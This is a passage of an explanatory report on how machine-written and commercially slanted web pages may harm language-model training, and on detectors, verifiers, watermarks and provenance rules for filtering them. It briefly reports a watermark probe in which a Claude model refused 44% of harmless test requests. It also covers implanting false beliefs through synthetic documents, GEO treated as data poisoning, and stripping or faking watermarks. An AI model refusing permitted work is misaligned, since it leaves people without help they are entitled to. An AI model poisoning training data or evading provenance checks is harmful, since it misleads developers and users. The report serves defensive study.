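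Being able to recognise planted text as machine-written does not seem to do much to stop a model from learning what the text claims. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers used machine-written documents to implant false facts in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they asked the original model to judge a sample of those documents, it rated most of them as highly synthetic.

### Wasted capacity

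Even accurate commercial text could harm a model by leaving it less room for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on biographies of invented people, which let them calculate how much information each model had stored. A model could store about two bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but about one if each fact appeared only 100 times. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

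They then filled seven eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other people. Most of these people never appeared in the text the model saw, so it could learn almost nothing lasting about them. The table compares the useful facts the models stored with what they stored after 100 encounters and no junk.

| Training text | Encounters with each useful fact | Useful information stored |
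|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Random junk | 100 | 5% |
| Random junk | 300 | 33% |
| Random junk | 600 | 67% |
| Random junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Repetitive junk | 100 | 100% |
| Random junk, useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| Random junk, useful text marked | 300 | 100% |

In the first row with junk, the model was trained on every useful fact as often as before but stored only a twentieth as much. Training on each fact ten times as often still did not fully make up for the loss.

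Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Twenty dehumidifier guides that reword the same few facts may therefore take up very little of a model's capacity. Guides that each invent their own noise measurement, or list the serial numbers of random products, are more like the random junk. The result for errors is almost the reverse, since a false figure does more harm when everyone copies it.

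Padding may also make a model learn slightly less from a page. When Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama 2 write the useful biographies, it added many irrelevant details, and the models trained on them stored slightly less of the information that mattered, with a greater loss in small models than in large ones.

The marker in the last two rows was a special token at the start of each useful text. It cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold after 100 encounters and eliminated it after 300. The model was given no explanation of the token, so it must have learned from the text itself that the marked passages were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li did not test real domain names, but they argue that putting one, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each page would have the same effect, because a model could learn which sites contain useful facts.

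The damage on the real web is probably much smaller than these figures. Seven eighths is far above the estimated machine-written share of a crawl, and few commercial pages are as useless to a model as a biography of someone who never appears again in its training data. The loss would also fall mainly on rare facts, because a model has many chances to learn a fact that appears thousands of times.

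### Reasoning

The last possible harm is to reasoning. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four finished models further on posts from X, formerly Twitter. The junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and each model then had a short round of instruction training.

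Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, answered 57.2% of a set of school science questions correctly after training on the junk, compared with 72.1% after training on the comparison posts. The original model scored 77.2% with the same instruction training, so even the comparison posts lowered the score. Most failures came from answering without working through the problem first. Ten times as much instruction training recovered only part of the loss, leaving the model 17 points below the original.

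Commercial pages have little in common with these posts. A dehumidifier guide, for example, is long and gets few reactions. Xing and colleagues separated the effects of shortness and popularity and found that each lowered the score on its own. Training on very short texts may also teach a model to give very short answers, which would explain much of the drop in score without any loss of underlying ability.

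The study's second definition of junk is closer to advertising. Another model picked out posts that were superficial or used attention-grabbing language, whatever their length or popularity. A model trained only on these posts scored 67.7%, compared with 76.6% for one trained on the better posts. Replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts raised the score to 77.6%, which removed the effect. In a real pretraining corpus, far more than a fifth of the text is non-commercial, and developers train on the commercial text from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. The study is a reason to test commercial text for this effect, but it is weak evidence that the effect exists.

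### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the harms by how well the evidence supports them for commercial pages in particular.

| Harm | Strength of the evidence | Text in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Learning errors that many pages repeat | Strong that repetition aids recall, moderate that copied errors benefit | Real web corpora for recall, constructed text for errors |
| Favouring a promoted brand | Strong before instruction training, weak after it | Hand-written praise mixed into real web pages |
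| Changing after a few hundred documents | Strong for rare triggers, weak for ordinary claims | Constructed documents |
| Storing fewer useful facts | Strong in artificial conditions, untested on web pages | Invented biographies |
| Reasoning less well | Weak | Real posts from X |

None of these experiments isolated the effect of real commercial pages. Kandpal and colleagues came closest, because corpora such as C4 contain many such pages, but they counted them together with everything else. Copied errors rank first partly for that reason, and partly because they can occur without a campaign or any intention to mislead. A publisher who asks a model to reword the top search results will also copy the mistakes in them.

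## Filtering with detectors and verifiers

A developer who wants to keep machine-written pages out of a corpus could run a detector on every page and delete the ones it flags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the detector's accuracy and cost, and on how closely machine authorship correlates with harm, since a wrong noise figure does the same damage whether a person or a model copied it.

### Two kinds of detector

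One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their output usually has low perplexity when another model scores it. But perplexity also depends on the subject. A machine-written page about an obscure compressor valve may have higher perplexity than a human-written page about the weather.

Binoculars, the detector presented in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), corrects for this by using two similar language models:

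score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

The score's numerator measures how unlikely the text's words are, on average, under one model, the observer. A second model predicts the next word at every position, and the denominator measures how unlikely those predictions are, on average, under the observer. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so dividing one by the other largely cancels its effect. A low score suggests that a model wrote the text.

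In an invented example, the weather page has a numerator of 2.6 and a denominator of 2.5, which gives a score of 1.04. The valve page has 3.2 and 4.0, which gives 0.80. The numerator alone would have made the valve page look more human. When classifying single pages, He and Govindan count any score below 0.902 as machine-written.

Binoculars needs no examples from the model that wrote a text, so in principle it can also detect text from models released after it. The other kind of detector, which includes Pangram's, is a classifier trained on labelled human-written and machine-written texts. It can learn any consistent pattern in those texts, but it may miss text from a model whose writing has different patterns. Open Pangram comes from the EditLens project, which classifies English texts as human-written, AI-edited or fully AI-generated.

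The two kinds of detector disagree most about texts with mixed authorship. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72% of fully machine-written English texts on one large benchmark. Open Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. Neither result is plainly wrong, because the model had typically produced about three quarters of the words. A developer's choice of detector therefore affects whether co-written texts are treated as machine-written.

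### False alarms

When most of the web is human-written, even a detector with a low false positive rate wrongly flags many sites. In the earlier example, 5% of sites were mostly machine-written, and the detector caught them all but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. For every 10,000 sites, it flagged 595, and 95 of those flags, or about one in six, were wrong.

If 24% of pages are machine-written, roughly the estimated share in the August 2026 crawl, the same detector flags 2,476 of 10,000 pages. Only 76 of those, about one in 33, are human-written. A flag is therefore more likely to be correct as the machine-written share of the web grows, provided the detector stays as accurate.

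The table repeats the sum with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text.

| Machine-written share | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flagged out of 10,000 | Human-written among them | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1% | 595 | 95 | 16% |
| 24% | 100% | 1% | 2,476 | 76 | 3% |
| 5% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 790 | 428 | 54% |
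| 24% | 72.5% | 4.5% | 2,082 | 342 | 16% |

A school that accuses students of cheating should worry most about the last column, but a corpus builder should worry more about the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written text lost. In the bottom row, the filter deletes 4.5% of the human-written pages and cuts the machine-written share of the corpus from 24% to about 8%. That could be worthwhile for a developer who already throws away most of a crawl.

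Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. He and Govindan cite a benchmark on which lowering Binoculars' false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine-written text it missed from 20% to 27%.

### Judging a whole site

In He and Govindan's study, judging each site from 15 pages instead of one cut the share of machine-written sites missed from 15.2% to 1.5%, and the share of human-written sites wrongly flagged from 0.70% to 0.12%. At the lower error rates, if 5% of sites were mostly machine-written, about one flag in 44 would be wrong.

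Most of the improvement came from the first five pages. The choice of pages also mattered. When He and Govindan stopped checking pages for length, prose and repeated text, their method missed 13.7% of the machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the others.

Pooling works because a detector's mistakes partly cancel out. Binoculars alone recognised 87% of the pages on the machine-written sites. If its mistakes on different pages were independent, a majority vote over 15 pages would misclassify about one such site in 4,500. The measured error rate is far higher, which suggests that the detector's mistakes on pages from the same site tend to occur together, perhaps because the pages share a template, a subject and an author.

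The method needs 15 suitable pages per site, which a content farm can easily supply. It can't assess most small sites, such as a plumber's site with a home page and two machine-written articles, because they have too few pages.

### Newer models and higher bills

He and Govindan's method caught nearly all the Wix sites they made in April 2025 but none of the 67 they made after Wix overhauled its site builder in September 2026. The median page on the new sites scored 0.97, well inside the human range, compared with 0.86 on the old ones.

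They also tested nine language models released in 2026, replacing the main text on seven sites with text from each model. The method missed every site by Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and the three OpenAI models tested (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol). It missed 86% of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5, but at most 29% of those by each of MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The test was small, but some models cheap enough for a content farm apparently remain detectable.

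Pangram's commercial detector recognised all 67 new Wix sites. In a separate check, it correctly classified all 660 Wix blog posts and all 660 web pages from 2014. Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them, even with the best possible cut-off.

The difficulty is the price. Classifying 100,000 sites cost about $300 in rented computing with Binoculars and would have cost more than $100,000 with Pangram. At those rates, judging 15 pages from each of the 40.2 million hosts in the August 2026 crawl would cost about $120,000 with Binoculars and more than $40 million with Pangram. The totals would be lower because many hosts have too few pages, and a large customer could presumably negotiate a discount, but Pangram would still cost far more.

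Open Pangram falls in between. Its weights are free, and Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 texts a second with it, nearly three times their rate with Binoculars. At that speed, checking a crawl of 2.14 billion pages would take one machine more than two years, or a hundred machines about eight days. Nobody has published a test of it on text from the newest models.

A developer could also train a small classifier on a sample of pages that Pangram has labeled, as developers already do with quality grades. The classifier would need new labels whenever popular models changed, and it would repeat Pangram's mistakes.

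Rewriting can also get text past a detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram gave high scores to academic texts that a model had rewritten, but that most of those high scores disappeared after "humanization", a further rewrite meant to make text look human. A publisher might humanize pages for fear of a search penalty, even with no reason to fool a corpus builder.

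### Whose pages are lost

Some kinds of human writing are wrongly flagged more often than others. On web pages from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 2.2% of English-only pages on .edu sites and 5.2% of those on .com sites. The bilingual pages are a bigger worry, with a false positive rate of 28.5%. They make up about a quarter of the pages with enough text to judge, and a page with the same text in English and a small language is valuable for learning the small language.

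Among all pages with some English, the best-linked sites had a higher false positive rate (12.9%) than sites in the middle of the ranking (9.0%). The mistakes also cluster by site, so a filter could remove most of one good source and leave others untouched. Binoculars may wrongly flag text that many models have memorised, such as the Bible. Leftover boilerplate can also lead to false positives. He and Govindan's method flagged an HP shopping site partly because its extracted text still contained disclaimers.

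According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for the detector Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists from its scope and warns that PDF extraction can cause errors. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the Allen Institute's corpus, so a detector's accuracy on web pages may not carry over to those documents.

Filters need particular care with formulaic writing, which they can mistake for machine-written text. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that scores batches of documents instead of single pages. It measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases and how much a text's perplexity varies across three small models, then calculates how far the batch differs from human text of the same kind. When they set the threshold carelessly, aiming for 5% false positives, the tool flagged 21.1% of legal, clinical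 and encyclopedic documents. Setting the threshold on a separate sample of each kind reduced the rate to 4.4%. Most of these test documents were generated from templates by software, so results might differ for real contracts and medical notes. They did not test writing by non-native speakers or texts in deliberately plain language, and they say both are likely to be wrongly flagged.

Filtering out correctly flagged pages can also remove valuable information. If a French roofer has a chatbot tidy up a list of towns served, the result is AI-edited text, which Open Pangram is built to flag. By contrast, the method from He and Govindan flagged at most three of 328 sites whose text a model had only polished. Binoculars does not detect mixed authorship, which is an advantage for developers who want to keep human information in machine-polished prose.

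### Does filtering improve the model?

An accurate filter can still fail to improve the model. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this on two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They cut Wikipedia articles into passages and had a model write a new second half for each passage from its first half. They then trained a fresh copy of the model further on a pool of human and machine-written passages, had it write the next set, and repeated this for nine rounds.

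Instead of deleting suspicious passages, they made them less likely to appear in the training data. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model wrote a passage, the passage's weight is:

weight = (1 − q)^b / (the sum of (1 − q)^b over all passages)

The constant b controls how harsh the weighting is. With b = 1, a passage with a q of 0.2 is eight times as likely to be drawn as one with a q of 0.9. With b = 2, it is 64 times as likely. A human-written passage that the detector wrongly suspects is therefore drawn less often but can still be included.

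When half the pool was human-written, models trained on the whole pool got worse over the rounds, while those trained on the weighted sample did not. The final models' perplexity was lower with weighting in all 12 comparisons, by 1.5% to 7.4% in 11 of them and by 26% in the other. The detector was right 95% of the time on familiar kinds of text, but only 86% on unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model, GPT-4.

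When the pool was half machine-written, weighting beat even a perfect filter that removed every machine-written passage. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that some synthetic text is useful. Part of the advantage may come from more training, since the weighted sample was one and a half times the size of the pool, while a perfect filter leaves only half of it.

The experiment is good evidence that an imperfect detector can prevent collapse in a small, closed loop. It is weaker evidence about web corpora, because the models were already pretrained and were then trained on the output of equally small models. Current models write far more convincing text, which is harder to detect and probably less harmful to train on.

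Myakala and colleagues tested SynthSentry more directly. They planted eight invented facts in 37 small batches of text, most of them machine-written or repetitive filler, then deleted the most suspicious batches and trained a small model on the rest. Without any filtering, the model recalled all eight facts amid hand-written filler and seven amid model-written filler, so the filter had almost no loss to repair. Recall stayed the same until they had deleted 60% of the batches. At 75%, it fell to six facts with hand-written filler and five with model-written filler, because little filler was left and the filter had started deleting the facts.

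They attribute this result to the test's design. The model trained for a fixed number of steps on so little text that each fact came up many times, and such repetition can hide the harm filler does. The test therefore isn't evidence against filtering in general, but it does show that a developer who sets a deletion quota above the true share of bad text will delete good text.

### Detecting pages shaped for AI search

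A filter for slanted recommendations may need to detect whether someone shaped a page to influence chatbots. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this in *GEO-Flag*. They collected 400 human-written pages on health, finance, technology and travel, then had models polish each one and write a new article from a summary of it. This gave them 1,200 pages without GEO. They produced another 2,000 by applying eight kinds of GEO to human-written and machine-written pages.

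Each detector's F1 score combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of optimised pages it catches. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that flags every page gets 0.770 on this test. Pangram scored 0.876 without any training for the task. The best of the other existing approaches, a simple model based on word frequencies, scored 0.880.

Those scores are misleading because models had done most of the optimising, so a detector could score well just by recognising machine prose. Such a detector would wrongly flag machine-written pages that nobody had optimised. The word-frequency model's false positive rate was 56 percentage points higher on those pages than on human-written ones.

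To prevent this, Chu and colleagues trained a small classifier on pairs of texts to raise its score when someone optimised a page for AI search and keep it the same when a model only polished the page. F1 rose from 0.862 to 0.944, and the gap in false positives shrank from 26 points to 11.

They ran the finished detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of all the pages and 16.4% of those dated 2026. Nobody knows which pages were actually optimised, and the earlier calculation about false alarms applies here too. If the detector caught 95% of optimised pages and wrongly flagged 4% of the rest (both hypothetical rates), the true share across all the pages would be about 5%.

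This filter targets the harm of brand promotion more directly than an authorship detector does, but it still can't distinguish an honest page from a slanted one, because clear headings and well-placed facts can help a truthful page get cited too. The test pages answered general questions, so the results provide little evidence about paid product rankings such as those in the Chinese network. That network changed its titles within months, and a classifier trained on the old style would have needed new examples.

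### Checking whether the content is correct

A verifier tries to keep correct text and remove errors, whoever wrote either. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good an imperfect verifier has to be. In their simplest case, a model labels examples with one of two answers and gets a share p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Wrong labels then outnumber correct ones in the training data if pψ is greater than (1 − p)φ. Rearranging gives the breakdown point:

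p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a new model learns the task perfectly if the share of wrong labels is below a threshold, and learns the exact opposite if the share is above it. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%. A mediocre verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%. For example, if 60 of 100 labels are wrong, the verifier keeps 36 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, so the model still learns the task.

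Feng and colleagues tested this by training models to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Their first model got 20% of answers right to within 1%. A new model trained on 10 million of its unverified answers did worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The break-even point was a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct answer and lets through about 54% of the wrong ones.

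News summaries were harder because no exact answer exists. The researchers had Llama 2 summarise articles and compared ways of choosing which summaries to train on. Choosing those closest to summaries by professional writers worked best. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its choices were about as useful as a random selection and less useful than Llama 2's own. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better verifier.

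Commercial pages lack the exact answers that make mathematics easy to verify. To check a dehumidifier's noise level, someone has to measure it or find a person who did. A verifier that searches the web will find the 20 guides that copied 35 decibels before it finds the three reviewers who measured 40. If it keeps 90% of the pages with the wrong figure and 30% of those with the right one, p* falls to 25%, which is worse than having no verifier. The theorem also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently, and copied errors violate that assumption.

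### Which filter for which harm

| Filter | Cost | Main weakness | Effect of newer models | Harm it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, by site | Low | Cannot judge most small sites | Severe loss of sensitivity | Repeated training on model output |
| Pangram, by page | High | Also flags useful edited text | Needs regular retraining | Repeated training on model output |
| SynthSentry | High without specialised chips | Barely tested on real text | Needs a new threshold | Loss of rare words and phrases |
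| GEO-Flag | Low | Cannot separate honest pages from slanted ones | Needs examples of new tactics | Brand promotion |
| Verifier | High for most product claims | Passes errors that its sources share | Small if it has exact answers | Copied errors |

Authorship detectors are least suited to preventing the harm with the best evidence, which is that models learn errors repeated across many pages. Detectors remove accurate machine-written guides along with wrong ones and keep any error that a person copied. They are reasonably well suited to limiting the slower losses from repeated training on model output, where down-weighting suspicious text is safer than deleting it.

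Screening in stages makes slow filters more practical. Myakala and colleagues ran their fast word statistics on everything and the slow perplexity test only on borderline batches, which cut the computing by 62%. A developer could similarly limit verification to product claims that many commercial pages repeat. Scattered errors do much less harm, and a single measurement of the dehumidifier would be enough to check the figure in all 20 guides.

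## Selecting text by marks, source and date

Detectors classify text as human-written or machine-written by its wording, but each new generation of models writes differently. Developers can also use provenance, the evidence of where a text came from, who published it and when, which does not depend on style. They can look for a mark that a model left in its output, or choose text by the site that published it or the date a crawler collected it.

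### How a watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that readers cannot see but a program can find. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed one that takes four steps for every token:

- A program converts the previous token into a number, using a fixed formula.
- The number sets the starting point of a random number generator, which divides the model's vocabulary into "green" tokens and "red" ones. The green share is γ.
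- The program adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for each green token.
- The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose a model describing a dehumidifier is equally likely to choose "quiet" or "silent", and only "quiet" is green. Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of "quiet" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. After "Barack", the model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and all the alternatives are green, its probability only falls to 99.3%. The watermark's signal therefore comes mostly from places where the model has more than one sensible next word.

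A detector repeats the first two steps on a finished text and counts the green tokens. It needs the formula but not the model, which makes it fast and cheap. It then calculates:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. A person who knows nothing about the lists should use about γT green tokens, and the bottom of the fraction is the typical random variation around that number. With γ at 0.5, 200 tokens of human writing should contain about 100 green ones. If a text contains 140, z is 40 divided by √50, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which here means at least 129 green tokens. They calculate that human writing should exceed it about three times in 100,000.

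A test of this watermark used about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, generated by a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The passages had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of those it missed were predictable text, such as human writing the model had memorised.

The test's low rate of false alarms matters most at the scale of a crawl. A single run on 2.14 billion human-written pages would wrongly flag about 64,000 of them, while Open Pangram, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, would wrongly flag 96 million.

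The real number would be higher than 64,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z test flags more unmarked text than the theory predicts. A page that repeats one phrase forty times, as many commercial pages do, also repeats its green or red tokens forty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. Each company also has its own key, so a developer who checks for ten watermarks has about ten times as many chances of a false alarm.

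Light editing does not remove the mark. Suppose all 1,000 tokens in a text are green, and someone who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can turn that token and the next one red, so at least 600 stay green and z is at least 6.3. Someone who doesn't know the lists would turn only about 200 tokens red, leaving a z of about 19. Having another model rewrite the whole text removes the mark far more effectively, because that model chooses nearly every word again.

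### Watermarks in current models

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token by what *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) calls a keyed tournament. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, and a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking score for each. The candidates are compared in pairs, the higher score wins, and the final winner becomes the next token. To someone without the key, either candidate in a pair is equally likely to win, so each token keeps its usual probability overall. Someone with the key can check whether the chosen tokens have suspiciously high scores.

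Claude uses a version of this method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic says the mark is weaker in short or factual passages and may be undetectable if Claude has only corrected someone's grammar. Google tested SynthID-Text on part of its Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

That last weakness is useful to a corpus builder. When a French roofer has Claude tidy up a list of towns served, nearly all the words are still the roofer's, so a watermark filter would probably keep the page. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a strict filter would delete a faithful translation of a human-written text along with a guide that Claude had made up.

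By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models. For six of the older ones, the mark may not appear reliably if the customer changes settings such as the temperature, so a publisher could lose it by accident. One of the six is Haiku 4.5, a small model of the kind that might suit a content farm.

The detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers access to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some others, but doesn't mention companies that want to filter a crawl. A university team might qualify as independent researchers, but a rival developer probably would not. Anthropic could publish the key instead, but then anyone could write a program to remove or fake the mark.

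Without the key, outsiders can hardly tell whether a model has a watermark, so developers have to rely on providers to say which models do. Desyatirikov tried to find Claude's watermark by giving the model prompts that ended in a choice between four words and checking whether its preferences shifted with the preceding digits. Ten versions of a published test found nothing in a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift, but the model refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the digits, so the planned analysis was inconclusive. When Anthropic later added watermarks to two other models, one of them developed a similar shift. That favours a watermark as the explanation, though an open model with no watermark also showed a shift as large in one test.

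### Traces in later models

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a watermark can leave traces in models trained on the marked text. If green tokens are unusually common in the training text, the new model becomes slightly more likely to produce them after the same preceding words. Anyone with the key can test the new model's output for this bias. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports evidence of such traces when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

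A developer could use this to check a finished model for text the filters missed. One company's output would reach 5% of the pages in a crawl like that of August 2026 only if its models had written about a fifth of all the machine-written pages. But these experiments further trained finished models on machine-written instructions and answers. Pretraining on trillions of tokens from many sources, with several different watermarks mixed in, could easily make the traces harder to detect.

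### Signed records

A signed record is a note attached to a file that lists the programs or people that made or changed the file. The main standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The program that makes the file signs the note with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the note is genuine and that the file has not changed since the note was signed.

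This works well for photographs but poorly for plain text. Claude, for example, attaches C2PA records to image files. But a publisher who pastes a chatbot's article into a web page copies only the words, so any note attached to a file is lost. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the EU's code of practice on marking AI content usually calls for at least two kinds of mark but accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, because such text cannot carry metadata.

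A newspaper could sign a whole web page or a PDF. The developer would have to check the signature before the extraction program strips the page down to its main text. A valid signature would help against forged copies by proving that the newspaper published those words and that nobody had changed them since, but it would not prove that a person wrote them.

### Marking duties in Europe and China

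Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

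According to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, content generated before 2 August does not have to be marked. Nearly all of the machine-written text in the August 2026 crawl will therefore remain permanently unmarked.

Providers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Freshfields summarises the parts that matter most for text:

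- Providers have to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens.
- They have to offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge.
- By 2 February 2027, they have to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable signpost in the content that names the right detector.

The last point could greatly help corpus builders, who could send a page to one service instead of dozens. But the code guarantees free access without volume limits only to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society organisations. Another law firm, PLMJ, reports that the code counts watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable mechanisms.

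The European Commission listed 266 signatories to the code on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), MiniMax, Amazon and xAI were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still follow the law if they offer such systems in the EU, and they have to show regulators that their own measures are adequate.

Publishers have much lighter duties than the companies that supply the AI. According to the European Commission, apart from deepfakes, they have to label only AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A machine-written news site needs labels unless it has an editor, while a dehumidifier guide probably needs none. Freshfields notes that under the code a publisher using this exemption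 has to identify the responsible person and document its review procedures, but doesn't have to record each review. A content farm could therefore meet the documentation requirement even if nobody read much of its text.

China's rules are broader. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on generated text and hidden labels in file metadata, and they require online platforms to check for the hidden labels. Here too, plain text loses its hidden label when someone copies it out of the file.

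Chinese law also requires advertising to be recognisable as advertising, but the GEO network that Tang and colleagues studied published hundreds of thousands of paid placements that read like ordinary articles. After the television exposé in March 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI applications, and in one bulletin it classed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues point out that such actions target individual agencies and articles, while the network behind them has thousands of accounts.

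### Who would keep the mark?

A publisher who benefits from passing as a human expert has no reason to keep a label saying a page is machine-written, and can easily avoid one. Visible labels are the easiest to delete. The publisher can remove a watermark by having a model that doesn't add one rewrite the page, or can use that model from the start.

Watermarking is hard to enforce on models with downloadable weights, because the usual watermarks are added as the program picks each token, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer controls that step. An early draft of the EU code suggested building the mark into the weights of such models during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). Freshfields reports that the final code softened the requirements for model-level marking. William Fry, also a law firm, explains that the AI Act's marking duty covers AI systems under open-source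 licences, but that companies that supply only the underlying model may just be encouraged to add marks.

A model can in principle be trained to watermark its own text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes models that learned to do this by imitating another model's watermarked output. They lost the ability after further training on normal text, so a determined user could remove it. Someone could also use the imitation technique to fake another company's watermark.

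Most publishers of machine-written pages want visits or sales, and they lose neither when a developer leaves their pages out of a training corpus, so exclusion gives them little reason to remove marks. Google doesn't penalise a page merely because a model wrote it, and the AutoBait operators didn't even remove their writing prompts from their sites. As long as only corpus builders act on watermarks, many publishers will probably leave them in place.

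Some publishers who practise GEO want future models to learn their claims, so they have a reason to remove watermarks. Other publishers would start to do so if search engines or advertisers used the same detectors to penalise them. A watermark filter is therefore likely to work best against carelessly mass-produced pages, and worst against the planted recommendations that a developer might most want to remove.

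Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of new machine-written pages come from watermarked models, that the mark survives on 80% of those, and that detectors catch 98% of the surviving marks. The watermark filter then removes 47% of the machine-written pages. If they made up 24% of a collection before filtering, they make up about 14% afterwards. Open Pangram would reduce the share to about 8%, but the watermark filter would delete almost no human-written pages.

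Style-based detectors can still recognise text from some of the models that leave no marks. In He and Govindan's tests, Binoculars caught most of the sites written by models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have not signed the code, but none of those written by models from OpenAI, which has. A developer could reasonably check for both marks and style. A developer who also rewrites web pages with a model should look for marks first, because rewriting destroys them.

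### Text from before ChatGPT

Text that a crawler stored before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is nearly free of language model output. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, compares such text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value for its low radioactivity.

A text has to be dated by when an independent crawler stored it. Burden and colleagues warn that anyone can change a page's own date stamp. The age of a site doesn't show when its text was written either, since many old sites have changed hands or switched to model output.

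Ordinary curation can discard evidence of a page's age. Because the Allen Institute keeps the latest copy of near-identical pages, a page from 2016 that is still online may enter the corpus with a date of 2024, which makes it look as if a chatbot could have written it. Recording the earliest date for each group would take almost no extra work and would rule out a chatbot as the author of many human-written pages.

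Text from before December 2022 still includes other kinds of bad text, such as link farms, spun articles, Demand Media's $15 guides and a great deal of machine translation. It also goes out of date. The cut-off is already four years old, so a model trained only on earlier text would have no information about any law, war or discovery since then, or about a dehumidifier released in 2025.

A later cut-off would let in some newer information, but also more machine-written text. Burden and colleagues think text from 2024 might still be clean enough. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimate imply that roughly 11% of pages had machine-written text in January 2025, less than half the share in August 2026. A developer can also keep newer pages but give older ones more weight, as in the analysis by Amin and colleagues.

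Burden and colleagues are mainly worried about competition. Companies that collected text before 2022 can keep using it, while newcomers have to gather theirs from a web that now contains a lot of model output. They think European competition law offers newcomers little help. A newcomer would have to show that the owner of the data dominates the market, that its refusal to share is abusive, and that it has no good reason to refuse. Such cases take years, and the owner can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy to justify refusing.

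They therefore propose a new system of access:

- Owners of large uncontaminated collections would have to share them with anyone who can show a need, at a price based on reasonable costs.
- A trusted body, such as an international organisation, would store text from before 2022 and add later text that it could verify.
- A global fund could collect royalties when developers train on the collection and pass some of the money to the main contributors. Non-commercial research might pay nothing.

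They acknowledge that one huge collection would be a privacy risk and a target for hackers or anyone who wanted to contaminate it. The body in charge would also have to stay trustworthy for decades.

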